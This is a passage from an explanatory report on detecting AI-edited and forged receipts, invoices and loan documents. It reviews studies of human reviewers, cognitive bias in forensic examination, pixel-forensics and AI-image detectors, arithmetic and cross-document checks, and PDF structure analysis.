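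The editing process introduced these mismatches, and the researchers noticed them and deliberately left them in. The reviewers caught 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, but only 5 of the 78 that contradicted another file. Nobody noticed that account numbers on the bank statements differed from those on the payslips. The reviewers caught none of the 31 files without a mismatch. Ren and colleagues did not test a fully consistent set of forgeries, which would have lacked the clues that led to all 14 catches.

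None of the reviewers' comments about appearance identified an edit. In seven of the savings-statement judgements, the reviewer also complained of cropped-looking transactions or an uneven background, but the bank's own statements have the same shaded bands. Reviewers suspected three more files for reasons unrelated to the forgery, such as a zero balance in a brokerage account that really was empty. Like the participants who distrusted creased receipts, these reviewers had no genuine example to compare against.

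The 10.6% cannot be generalized to the profession. The study had three reviewers, each with a different applicant's package, so their skill cannot be separated from the difficulty of the files. All the source documents belonged to one person. The packages contained no genuine files, so the study could not measure how often these reviewers would have doubted an honest applicant. Marking a file clear also does not mean approving a loan, since a lender may still telephone the employer.

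The study's records also have weaknesses. One reviewer later reported mislabelling results and changed 18 files from suspicious to clear, which cut the total of suspicious files from 33 to 15. The first author alone judged whether a concern traced to an edit. The finding suits a company that sells detectors, and outsiders cannot check it because the researchers will not share the forged files or the reviewers' raw assessments.

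### The missing trial

Neither study tested qualified forensic document examiners. The receipt trial by Zhang and colleagues didn't either, nor did a trial with links to Scam.ai that showed people documents edited with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 beside the originals. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a black-box study of qualified examiners on AI-generated or AI-edited documents, so their error rate on such documents is unknown.

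The profession has acknowledged part of this gap. OSAC, the US body that develops forensic standards, gives high priority to research on whether examiners can tell AI-generated handwriting from human handwriting, particularly on copies. OSAC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence-generated handwriting/signatures and the effect on handwriting examinations*, approved in June 2025, says no research has yet filled this gap. OSAC's *Detection of Machine Writing versus Human Writing* (2026) covers the same question for signing machines, which hold a real pen, and reports only limited research. Neither covers typed documents such as payslips and invoices.

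The closest existing work is on signatures. *Generative adversarial network for falsification of handwritten signatures* (2025) describes an AI model that imitates a signature from a few examples. Traditional examination methods were good enough to reject its forgeries, but mostly because the images were of visibly lower quality. The researchers expect that the quality could improve.

*The Use of AI in Forensic Document Examination*, from ASQDE, a society of document examiners, calls for parallel tests of software, a large group of trained examiners and a large group of untrained people before the software may replace an examiner's conclusion about who wrote something. The society wants separate results for simple and complex writing, for tracings, and for skilled and unskilled forgers. The same design would show whether training helps people recognise AI forgeries, but it covers only handwriting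 and would need extending to photographs of receipts and native PDFs.

### How knowing the case changes what examiners see

Dror has spent about two decades showing that competent, honest examiners judge the same evidence differently depending on what they know about the case. In a small early experiment, he gave fingerprint examiners prints they had already judged, this time with a story that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements, as Stewart and Kukucka recount in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025). In another study, DNA analysts reached different opinions of the same mixed sample if they knew that one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain.

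His largest demonstration involved gunshot deaths. Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, sent autopsy photographs from four cases to 252 people recruited through a US organisation of medical examiners. Everyone saw the same photographs, but some read a background story suggesting suicide and others one suggesting homicide. With the suicide story, participants reached 153 final verdicts of suicide and 25 of homicide. With the homicide story, they reached 10 of suicide and 181 of homicide.

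Investigators legitimately use the circumstances of a death to classify it, so this is not entirely an error. But it shows how easily a story can outweigh physical evidence.

For documents, the direct evidence is older and weaker. Miller (1984), in *Bias Among Forensic Document Examiners*, tested 12 college students with slight training in handwriting comparison. Six compared three questioned cheques with one suspect's writing and received biasing information. Four of them wrongly identified the suspect. The other six compared the cheques with writing from three suspects, and all six correctly ruled out every suspect. The groups differed in both the information they received and the number of suspects, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the errors.

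*Do confessions taint perceptions of handwriting evidence?* (2014) isolated the effect of a confession. Participants, who were also not document examiners, were more likely to conclude wrongly that the defendant's handwriting matched the culprit's if they had read that the defendant had confessed.

There is little reason to think that examiners are immune to bias. Dror argues that experience can make bias worse, because it strengthens expectations, and that willpower does not remove it. Stewart and Kukucka found only one experiment that compared experts with novices, and in it background information swayed experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. Stoel, Dror and Miller (2014) revisited *Bias Among Forensic Document Examiners* and found that laboratories had adopted few of Miller's suggestions after 28 years.

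Some practitioners reply that background information makes decisions more accurate, and sometimes it does. In the experiment behind *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, people were more accurate and more confident when the information pointed to the right answer, and less accurate and less confident when it pointed to the wrong one. An insurer might reasonably say that a claimant with a history of fraud is more likely to send a forged receipt.

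But the insurer already has that history. If the history also influences the receipt's examiner, it counts twice in the final decision, once openly and once as a hidden part of the examiner's finding. The claims manager can weigh the history alongside an examination that did not depend on it.

### Revealing information in stages

The usual remedy is to control the order in which an examiner receives information. In an older procedure called sequential unmasking, the examiner studies the questioned item and writes down what she sees before receiving the reference material, such as the suspect's fingerprint or handwriting. She may change her notes afterwards if she records the change.

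Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because recording a biased change does not make it less biased. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, also requires examiners to state their confidence in each observation before they see the reference. Laboratories can then limit later changes, for instance by allowing additions but no deletions, or by sending any reversal of a confident judgement to another examiner who does not know the first result. The FBI moved towards this order of work partly because it had wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield.

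An expanded version covers all the information in a case, not just reference samples. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a worksheet on which an analyst rates each item from 1 to 5 for biasing power, objectivity and relevance, and then notes how to limit any harm. CSAFE is a publicly funded forensic science centre at Iowa State University. For an insurer checking a repair invoice, the results might look like this:

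| Information | Relevance to forgery | Biasing power | When the reviewer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice itself | High | Low | First |
| Other documents in the same claim | High | Moderate | Second, after written notes on the invoice |
| A detector's score | Moderate | High | After a recorded judgement |
| The claimant's earlier claims | Low | High | Never; it goes to the claims manager |

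The loan study shows why decisions about what reviewers see should consider how relevant the information is as well as how much it might bias them. A lender that showed reviewers one file at a time to protect them from bias would have lost the five detections that depended on comparing files.

Staging does not guarantee a sound final answer. In the gunshot experiment, some participants gave a verdict on the photographs before they read the story. In one case, 20 of them chose homicide and none chose suicide. After reading the suicide story, 19 chose suicide and 2 chose homicide. Staging still leaves a record of the first verdicts, so a supervisor or a court could see that the story had changed the participants' minds.

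It is less clear how well the method works outside the laboratory. *Decision-making at the crime scene* found it uncertain how investigators could apply it at a crime scene. It should be easier to apply to documents, since an office can change its software to separate an invoice from the claim notes.

### When the reviewer sees a score first

Software increasingly scores documents before anyone reads them. Relying too much on its output is called automation bias. The best evidence of this bias among experts comes from fingerprint searches, in which software ranks the stored prints that most resemble one from a crime scene. Dror and his co-workers shuffled the ranking before giving it to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

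Stewart and Kukucka tested whether numerical scores bias how people compare faces. Each of 149 members of the public compared a surveillance image of a robber with three faces that facial recognition software had supposedly proposed, labelled with randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the face labelled 98 as more similar to the robber (4.21) than those labelled 90 (3.58) or 84 (3.20). Yet when they had to name the robber, they chose the three faces about equally often.

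In a second task, the faces came with random biographical notes instead of scores. People who named a culprit chose the man whose note mentioned similar past convictions 51.2% of the time, roughly twice as often as either of the others. The scores had changed only how similar the faces looked, not whom people accused. This comparison is shaky because the two tasks used different faces and most participants failed an attention check.

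None of these experiments involved documents, so the size of the effect on someone reviewing a receipt is unknown. A reviewer who sees a high score may read ordinary creases as confirmation of forgery, while one who sees a low score may hardly look. Low scores are the greater worry with models like those tested in Montreal, which missed most of the strongest fakes and usually reported very high confidence. GPT-5.1 was right only 29% of the time when it gave its top confidence rating, on a set in which six in seven pictures were AI-made.

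Deference would also remove the main benefit of using both human reviewers and models. The participants in Montreal corrected many of the models' errors without seeing the models' answers. A reviewer who has seen a model's score is no longer an independent check, so her agreement adds little. Dror cites an Oregon court that in 2024 refused to admit a second firearms examiner's verification because that examiner had known the first one's conclusion.

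Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the score until the user has recorded a decision. A document reviewer would write down her verdict, reasons and confidence rating before seeing the score. She could then change her mind, but the original entry would stay on file. If she abandons a judgement she was sure of, a colleague who has seen neither the verdict nor the score should examine the document.

Large institutions use detectors to decide which documents a person should read, so a reviewer knows that any file she receives was flagged, even if the detector's score is hidden from her. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding known-innocent faces to the lists that facial recognition software produces, and the same idea would work here. If an insurer mixes in unflagged documents that it has already confirmed with their issuers, a reviewer can no longer assume that every document she sees is suspect.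 The insurer also learns how often she rejects genuine documents, which is the figure missing from the loan study.

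## Can software find AI-made changes in the image of a document?

The score that a reviewer sees, or that decides which files she sees, often comes from software that analyses pixels. Each step in an image's history, from capture by the camera's sensor to the last save, leaves faint marks across the whole image. Much of this software looks for areas where the marks differ from their surroundings, because an edited area has a different history. This method works well on cut-and-paste forgeries, but much less well on changes drawn by an AI model.

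### The seam around a pasted patch

JPEG, the usual format for photographs, makes files smaller by discarding detail. It divides the picture into squares of eight by eight pixels, describes each square as a mixture of patterns from smooth to very fine, and rounds the amount of each pattern. The finest patterns, or high frequencies, are rounded most coarsely because people hardly notice them. This process leaves a faint grid that software can find, although people overlook it.

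If someone copies a "9" from one photographed receipt onto another, the digit keeps the compression grid of its original photo, which lines up with the new photo's grid at only one of 64 possible offsets. Its values may also have been rounded more coarsely or more finely than those of the paper around it. Saving the edited photo compresses everything again, but often leaves enough of the older traces to show that the digit was pasted in.

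Each camera also leaves its own fixed pattern of noise on the photographs it takes, because the light-sensing elements on its sensor respond slightly differently from one another. An examiner who has the camera can look for its pattern in a disputed picture, but a claims department rarely has the customer's phone.

Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *TruFor*, describe a detector that needs no camera because it compares parts of the same picture with each other. They trained its first component on 24,757 genuine photographs from 1,475 camera models, which they resized, compressed and relit in 512 combinations to supply many editing histories. The component learns to give matching outputs for patches of 64 by 64 pixels that share a camera model, a position in the frame and an editing history, and different outputs for all others. On a new picture, it suppresses most of the visible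 content and leaves a learned noise fingerprint that should be regular across the whole picture, so a patch from elsewhere disrupts this pattern.

A second component, this one trained on forged examples, combines the fingerprint with the colour image and marks areas that look out of place. Genuine images have odd areas too, so TruFor estimates how reliable each part of this map is before computing a single score for the whole image. The method suits photographed paper documents, but a statement exported from a PDF never passed through a camera, so it has no sensor noise to compare.

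DocTamper was an attempt to do the same job for documents. It consists of 170,000 document images, in which conventional editing replaced, inserted or deleted characters and words, and a detector trained on them. The *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026), by entrants in a contest on forged text images, describes the detector as having two streams. One analyses the picture itself, and the other analyses its frequencies, using the table in which JPEG records how coarsely it rounded each frequency. The detector combines the two to give every pixel a probability of alteration. A replaced word may stand out because of its compression or irregular typography.

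### Why an AI edit leaves less to find

An AI model that changes a total draws new pixels for a small area and fits them to the lettering, paper and lighting around it, which researchers call inpainting. According to Wu and colleagues, one of whom works for Scam.ai, a company that sells detectors, this removes the clues that software usually looks for. The digits don't come from a second photograph, so there is no second grid, and software that searches for duplicated patches finds none. The noise in the new pixels also closely resembles the noise nearby. Das and colleagues add that AI models have learned to match fonts, spacing and background, which a person with an image editor can only approximate. They think some traces may survive in the local noise.

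Wu and colleagues tested three tools on 812 of their AI-edited receipts and forms and the 812 genuine originals, without first training the tools on such edits. The AUCs were 0.751 for TruFor, 0.563 for DocTamper and 0.509 for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues compare these results with the AUCs that the tools' developers reported on older forgeries, which were 0.96 for TruFor and 0.98 for DocTamper.

That comparison is loose because TruFor's 0.96 comes from a set of ordinary photographs. The drop could be due to the AI editing, the switch to documents, or both, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Their handling of the files may also have hurt the tools' performance. They resized every image to 1,024 pixels square for TruFor, although some of the forms were 7,016 pixels tall, and TruFor's developers warn that resizing can easily remove forensic traces. The images were also PNG files, which lack the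 JPEG rounding table that DocTamper's frequency stream uses.

GPT-4o's result needs caution for different reasons. The model was old by February 2026, and many of the edits left nothing for a reader to catch. For example, nothing else on a receipt contradicts a wrong telephone number. According to Wu and colleagues' description of the dataset, 1,388 of the 4,061 edits changed a telephone number or shop address, and only 404 changed a menu price.

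TruFor was better at locating edits than at detecting whether an image had been altered. Its map ranked altered pixels above unaltered ones 91.6% of the time, although the area it marked overlapped poorly with the altered area. Wu and colleagues infer that recalibrating the final score might close much of the gap. That may be optimistic, because most of a receipt is blank and every edit was on print, so a map that reacted to any print would also rank the altered pixels highly.

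TruFor's success also depended on which model made the edit. Its AUC was 0.778 for edits by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 0.521 for edits by Ideogram, another image model. Only 85 test images came from Ideogram, so the true AUC for its edits could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.60.

### The control experiment

In April 2026 an overlapping team, again linked to Scam.ai, repeated the test in *When the Forger Is the Judge*, using OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2 to edit more than 3,000 receipts and forms. This time they also ran both tools on ordinary cut-and-paste forgeries, called splices, as a control.

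| | Older benchmark (developers' figures) | Ordinary splices (control) | Gemini and Ideogram edits | GPT-Image-2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor, AUC | 0.96 | 0.962 | 0.751 | 0.599 |
| DocTamper, AUC | 0.98 | 0.852 | 0.563 | 0.585 |

In the control, the two tools usually found the seams in spliced images, so a faulty installation cannot explain the scores of 0.599 and 0.585. If those images were documents like the AI-edited ones and were prepared the same way, the control also answers the objections to the earlier comparison, because neither the use of documents nor the file handling could be the main cause of the scores. Most likely, GPT-Image-2 leaves little of what these tools look for.

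GPT-Image-2's edits may still leave traces that the two tools missed, since both tools are several years old and neither had trained on such edits. The splices may also have been easier to find than a careful forger's work.

People did worse than the software. Participants who saw a forged document beside its original picked the forged one 50.1% of the time. This is the same kind of measure as an AUC, with a person doing the ranking, so it can be compared with TruFor's 0.599. Seeing the original should have helped, because comparing the two shows which field differs. Perhaps people never found that field, or found it but could not tell which version was real.

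GPT-Image-2 also did poorly at detecting its own fakes, labeling them genuine nearly 85% of the time, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. More detailed instructions made it less accurate by prompting false reasoning.

### Detectors of edits and detectors of whole images

TruFor and DocTamper look for a part of the image that does not match the rest. A receipt generated entirely by AI has no such part, so methods like these can fail to flag it.

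Other detectors estimate whether the image as a whole came from a generator. When an edit covers 0.9% of a receipt, their result depends mostly on the other 99.1%, which is a genuine photograph. Wu and colleagues left two such detectors out of their test because they thought it would be unfair to judge them on small edits. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found that most of the detectors they tested responded mainly to a faint trace that the generator leaves across the whole picture, and hardly to the new content.

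Many detectors examine only a square from the centre of the image, which can make this worse. At full resolution, a crop of 336 by 336 pixels covers less than 1% of a 12-megapixel phone photograph, so it would miss a changed total near the bottom of a receipt. Fu and colleagues took 25 crops from each AI-made picture and compared the highest score with the central crop's score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap averaged 0.327 for documents and 0.241 for everyday scenes. The evidence in a document sits in a few places, which a central crop can easily miss.

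Some editing tools redraw the entire picture even when the user asks them to change one word. The whole-image detector then has traces of AI generation to find, but the localiser has no original areas left to compare with the edit. A claims department cannot know in advance which kind of file it will get, so it needs both detectors.

Researchers have started to combine several models in one system. The Michigan State entry in the 2026 contest uses DocTamper to propose suspicious regions, a multimodal model to discard implausible ones, and a second pass to examine the text in the rest. Qiu (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Detection, Localization and Explanation for Text-Centric Image Forensics*, chains a detector, a localiser and a model that writes up the findings. That entry came second with a score of 0.638, which covers all three tasks and is not a detection rate. Using a single model for everything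 has worked less well so far. Fu and colleagues tested SICA, a model designed for deepfakes, generated images, edited photographs and forged documents, and it was right 53.7% of the time on their documents.

### What other research groups found

No independent researchers seem to have repeated Scam.ai's exact test of TruFor and DocTamper on tiny AI edits. Researchers at Chinese universities, Baidu and the payments company Ant Group have tested many other detectors on related material, and their results support the same conclusion.

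Fu and colleagues, the Nanjing and Baidu group, first tested six detectors on documents and everyday scenes. They used 545 photographs of each and had the same generators remake both sets. The average AUC was about 0.07 lower on documents. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector DDA caught 73% of the AI-made everyday scenes and 59% of the AI-made documents.

They then built a larger collection, AIGDoc, with 27,000 AI-made document images from 13 generators and editing models. Half the images in each test were genuine, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Of the nine existing detectors, the best, PROBE, averaged 70.2%, and the other eight ranged from 50.6% to 66.7%. Accuracy varied widely between generators. PROBE was right 99.5% of the time on documents from ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 and 51.2% on documents from GPT-Image-2.

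The worst results came from born-digital documents, which never existed on paper. B-Free, one of the better detectors on photographs, was right only 17.5% of the time when such files had been edited with Google's Nano Banana 2. On an even mix of genuine and edited documents, a score that low is possible only if the detector wrongly flags at least 65% of the genuine ones. Detectors trained on camera photographs may mistake clean digital pages for artificial ones. A lender that accepts exported statements could therefore do real harm by using a detector that performs respectably on phone photographs.

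*TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 specialised detectors and three multimodal models on 20,000 text-rich images in 28 languages. Four-fifths of these were screen captures of things like news pages and only a fifth showed paper, so the collection differs from the documents an insurer would typically receive. No method reached 80% accuracy. The best, GAPL, caught 76.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 17.5% of the real images. The multimodal models wrongly flagged only 1.2% to 6.6% of the real images but also caught fewer fakes, with GPT-5.4 catching 37.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 55.1%. GPT-5.4 was 55.5 percentage points better at recognising GPT-Image-2's pictures of ordinary scenes than its pictures of text.

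Another benchmark from June, *A Multi-Domain Benchmark for Detecting AI-Generated Text-Rich Images* (2026), covers 8,602 pictures made by GPT-Image-2, including receipts, tables and posters. Detectors that did well on one category often failed on another, and JPEG compression badly disrupted even the strongest conventional detector.

The two larger studies found opposite effects of text on detection. Zhang, Miao and colleagues report a "Text Density Curse", with the accuracy of one detector, Gram-Net, falling from 88.6% on images with the least text to 45.6% on those with the most. In Fu and colleagues' study, the detector DDA caught 44.6% of AI-made samples in crops without text and 63.1% in crops full of it, at the same false positive rate.

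Fu and colleagues offer a good explanation. Dense text lowers a detector's scores for both genuine and AI-made images, so a fixed threshold catches fewer fakes. With a lower threshold, the two groups are easier to separate than on blank paper, because the generator's traces concentrate around the edges of letters. This cannot fully explain the results on TextFake, where several detectors separated fakes from genuine images poorly at any threshold, but those images were mostly screenshots. In photographed documents, the printed areas are probably the best place to look for these traces.

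### What training on the right forgeries achieves

All of these tests used material the detectors had not trained on. That is a fair way to test an off-the-shelf product, but it gives little evidence of how good a detector could become. The best argument for detectors is that suitable training improves them a great deal.

Fu and colleagues showed this in steps, starting with a general vision model that they trained to tell genuine photographs from copies encoded and redrawn by an older generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. With central crops of everyday photographs, it averaged 69.5% on AIGDoc, about the same as PROBE. Using the part of each picture with the most text instead raised the average to 79.1%, and also replacing the everyday photographs with 46,000 photographs of documents raised it to 85.3%.

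| Test images | PROBE, best existing detector | Text-rich crops, everyday training photographs | Text-rich crops, document training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by Seedream 4.5 | 99.5% | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| Generated by GPT-Image-2 | 51.2% | 59.7% | 83.9% |
| Generated by Nano Banana 2 | 63.9% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Photographs edited by FLUX.1 Kontext | 50.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% |
| Born-digital files edited by Nano Banana 2 | 36.1% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
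| Average of all 17 tests | 70.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |

None of the 13 generators in the test was used in this training, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar generators. The improvement was large for GPT-Image-2, but document training made no useful difference against Nano Banana 2. On born-digital files from that model, the detector still did no better than chance, possibly because the training photographs all came from cameras.

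Detectors can score higher when their training forgeries come from the same generators as the test forgeries. For *Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, Qu, Zhong and colleagues built a collection of 793,731 AI-made or AI-edited text images in 108 categories. They trained their detector, DS-Net, on the output of five generators and tested it on eight sets of images. One set resembled the training material, and the other seven differed from it in various ways. The detector had to classify each image as genuine, wholly generated or locally edited, so random guessing would score about 33%. They also measured how well it located the edited text, using a score that reaches 100 only if the detector finds every edit and marks nothing else.

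| Test images | Correct verdict | Locating the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of image, same generators | 93.2% | 83.6 |
| New kinds of image | 94.0% | 86.1 |
| New language | 92.6% | 72.1 |
| New generators | 80.8% | 68.7 |
| New kinds of image and new generators | 67.9% | 45.3 |
| New language and new generators | 63.5% | 39.4 |
| Edits made by hand with commercial software and apps | 61.7% | 12.3 |

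A detector performed well on a kind of document it had never seen, but whether it had seen the generator mattered far more. Qu and colleagues also retrained seven earlier methods on the same material. All seven scored between 92% and 93% on familiar generators, so the training data accounts for most of the success there, but they fell to about 75% on new generators.

DS-Net's lead there came from training on more varied fakes. Only a few generators draw text well, so a network trained only on text images tends to memorise the traces peculiar to each one. Qu and colleagues added fake pictures of other subjects, taken from a collection that covers more than 4,800 generators. They cut these pictures into patches and shuffled them, which destroys the meaning of the scene and forces the network to rely on local traces. A further training step aligns the traces it finds in ordinary pictures with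 those in text.

Broad training may improve detection further. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77% accuracy on a benchmark of GPT-Image-2 pictures that had defeated many older detectors, which suggests that the near-chance scores of TruFor and DocTamper are not a permanent limit. But the model did less well than DocTamper's specialised detector on DocTamper's own test images, scoring 73.3 against 80.3, and its high score on generated pictures does not show that it would notice one repainted digit.

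The most discouraging DS-Net result is in the bottom row, for images that people altered by hand with four commercial products, including a popular scanning app. Qu and colleagues think these apps' edits are hard to detect because each app has its own generator, which its owner has tuned for realism, and because further processing hides the traces. A vendor can train a detector on an open model's output as soon as the model is released, but collecting enough examples from a closed app takes longer, and the app may change in the meantime. An employee who wants to raise the total on a lunch receipt is likely to use such an app, so an expenses department should expect results closer to 61.7% than to 93.2%.

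## Do checks on the content and the file work better than checks on the image?

An image model that repaints the total on an invoice fits the new digits to the surrounding paper and print, but it may not update the tax or line items to match. Content checks test whether the figures add up, whether account numbers agree from page to page and whether the supplier exists. File checks examine how a PDF was made, including its fonts, its earlier versions and the software that wrote it. Both can expose a forgery that looks perfect, as long as the forger has left something inconsistent.

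### One invoice, four checks

Suppose an insurer receives a plumber's invoice after a leak. It lists three radiators at £140 each, six hours' labour at £45 an hour and £60 of pipework, for a subtotal of £750. VAT at 20% adds £150, bringing the total to £900. The invoice also gives the plumber's bank account, and the insurer has an earlier invoice from the same firm. The table shows how four simple checks respond to different forgeries.

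| Forgery | Lines add up to subtotal? | Tax is 20% of subtotal? | Subtotal plus tax equals total? | Account matches earlier invoice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total changed to £1,900 | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Tax changed to £210 and total to £960 | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Subtotal changed to £1,750, tax to £350 and total to £2,100 | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account number changed | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
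| Labour changed to 16 hours, and everything recalculated to £1,440 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole invoice invented in the plumber's name, with correct sums and the real account number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nothing on the page reveals the extra ten hours of labour. To spot them, the insurer would need a quote or a rough idea of how long it takes to fit three radiators. Looking up the plumber in a company register reveals an invented firm, but not the invented invoice in the last row, because that firm is real.

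Genuine invoices fail these checks too. A discount, a deposit already paid or an item taxed at a lower rate can make the figures seem not to add up, and so can rounding. If three items cost £4.99 each before 20% tax, a supplier who rounds the tax on each item charges £3.00 in tax, and one who rounds it once on the subtotal charges £2.99. Software can also misread a digit on a creased receipt and flag a correct total as wrong. An insurer therefore has to measure how often the genuine invoices it receives fail before it treats a failure as a warning.

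### Receipts that did not add up

Wrong sums seem to have been the main clue that a receipt was fake in GPT4o-Receipt, a collection of 935 AI-generated and 300 genuine receipts. Zhang and colleagues built the collection, and their corresponding author works for the detector company Scam.ai. GPT-4o first wrote the text of each AI-generated receipt, with eight to ten items, tax at 8.25% and a total. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 then drew a photograph of a receipt with that text. The researchers believe the errors arose in the drawing, because an image model draws digits as shapes and does not calculate with them.

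Five multimodal models rated how real each receipt looked, checked its sums and the plausibility of details such as the address, and gave a verdict. Thirty annotators each saw about 100 receipts and rated only how real they looked, typically taking 14 seconds per receipt. The researchers counted any rating of 3 or lower out of 5 as a verdict of "AI-made".

The judges were ranked by F1, a score that combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged receipts that are AI-made. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, so a low value for either lowers it. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 909 of the 935 generated receipts, a detection rate of 97.2%, and wrongly flagged 21 genuine ones, which made its precision 97.7%. Its F1 was 0.975.

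| Judge | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 | F1 if the sums had been right (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 0.975 | 0.918 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 0.890 | 0.840 |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Human annotators | 77.0% | 12.0% | 0.852 | |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 0.685 | 0.518 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 0.204 | 0.116 |
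| Calling every receipt AI-made | 100% | 100% | 0.862 | |

When most items are fake, a judge can get a high F1 score by calling nearly everything fake. Three-quarters of these receipts were AI-generated, so labelling every receipt as AI-generated would score 0.862. Grok 4 came close to doing that and scored 0.873, higher than the human annotators, who wrongly flagged far fewer genuine receipts. If half the receipts had been genuine, the same behaviour would have given Grok 4 an F1 of about 0.69.

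Zhang and colleagues conclude that people see the visual flaws in AI receipts better than models do but detect fewer fakes, because nobody can see a wrong sum at a glance. The experiment supports only part of this. The annotators separated real from generated receipts more sharply than any model, rating the generated ones 1.87 points lower on average. But they were not asked to check the sums, which a claims handler could do with a calculator.

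### How strong was the arithmetic clue?

Claude Sonnet 4 reported a wrong sum on 97.2% of the generated receipts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 85.9%. Zhang and colleagues write that such findings match real errors, but list the lack of independently verified sums as a limitation. The models disagreed on questions that have a right answer, with Claude Sonnet 4 reporting rounding errors on 45.2% of these receipts and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 9.0%. The published error rates don't cover genuine receipts, so it is hard to know how strongly a reported error suggests forgery, especially from a model like Grok 4 that suspected nearly everything.

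Claude Sonnet 4 called 97.2% of the generated receipts AI-made, reported a wrong sum on 97.2% and rated 97.2% at 3 or lower for realism. The match may be a coincidence, or the model may have formed one overall impression and filled in the separate checks to agree with it. If so, its reports of wrong sums are weak evidence of why it succeeded.

The same doubt applies to the last column of the table, which estimates how the models would do on receipts with correct sums. For this estimate, the researchers counted a detection only if the model had also rated the receipt 2 or lower for realism or found a factual fault, such as an address in "Anytown, USA". The three highest-scoring models kept at least 94% of their F1. But the models had judged realism and factual faults on receipts with wrong sums, and noticing a wrong sum could have made them harsher about everything else. Testing them on new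 receipts with correct sums would resolve this doubt.

File format is a further problem, because every generated image was a PNG and every genuine one a JPEG. JPEG compression leaves visible traces that PNG does not, so a model could have separated the groups without looking for signs of forgery. GPT-5 Nano did not, since it gave the two groups almost identical realism scores. The result for Claude Sonnet 4 will remain uncertain until someone repeats the test with all the images in one format. The model code listed for Claude Sonnet 4 is also that of the later Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caught only about half of the fakes in the TextFake collection, though few of those images had sums to check.

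As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of the arithmetic errors that later image models make. Zhang and colleagues expect the clue to fade, and their account of the errors suggests why. If the image model miscopied sums that were correct in the text, the errors will disappear once image models copy text reliably, even if the models still can't add. The clue should last longer for AI-edited documents, because changing only the total on a genuine receipt creates a contradiction however good the image model is.

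An ordinary program probably checks arithmetic better than a multimodal model. It can read the digits with text-recognition software, add them the same way every time, and show a reviewer which line failed.

### Contradictions outside the page

Many forgeries don't change the amounts. In the loan study by Ren and colleagues, who are Scam.ai employees, the AI agents changed none, so adding up the figures would have found nothing. Comparing identifiers was more promising. The researchers' own checks found a contradiction in 101 of the 132 files, while the loan reviewers reported contradictions in 14.

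Matching details across documents would be harder for a lender's software than for the researchers, who had the genuine originals and so knew which differences came from the edits. An honest applicant's documents may also differ, because the applicant has several bank accounts or a new address, or because one bank shows only the last four digits of an account number and another shows more. The study did not measure how often a matching program would wrongly flag such people.

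Other contradictions are visible only to someone with outside knowledge. Indonesian shops rarely charge fractions of a rupiah, so the receipt amount that Wu and colleagues changed to 15,710.64 would look odd to a local accountant even if the image were convincing. A degree certificate dated before the university opened would be a similar case. *CogniCred* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ECCV computer-vision conference, tests multimodal models on a dataset of credential forgeries that take reasoning to detect. Existing methods rely mainly on visual cues, so *DocShield* (2026) describes a system that combines visual evidence with such reasoning and explains its findings.

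This knowledge has to be correct and current. A model whose training data doesn't include a newly opened clinic may output that the clinic does not exist. But a reviewer can check a stated reason more easily than a score based on pixel noise.

### What a PDF contains besides the page

A PDF is a collection of numbered objects, such as fonts, images and the instructions that place text on a page. It usually contains metadata naming the program that wrote it and the dates it was created and modified. When somebody edits a PDF, the editing program may rewrite the whole file, or it may add the changed objects at the end and leave the old ones in place. In the second case, an examiner can sometimes recover the earlier version and compare it with the current one, which provides some of the clearest evidence of alteration.

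Millet, Valade and colleagues (2026), in *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection*, combined several such checks in one program. It examines a PDF's metadata, structure, fonts and images, and checks for objects that cover others. It also compares the text stored in the file with the text that recognition software extracts from the displayed page. One falsified French sick-leave certificate would have given a reader no reason for doubt, but its stored text contained one doctor's name and the page showed another.

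Comparing a file's stored text with its displayed text also makes content checks more reliable. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) showed that the text software extracts from a PDF can differ arbitrarily from what a reader sees. A program that adds up only the stored figures may approve an invoice that displays a different total.

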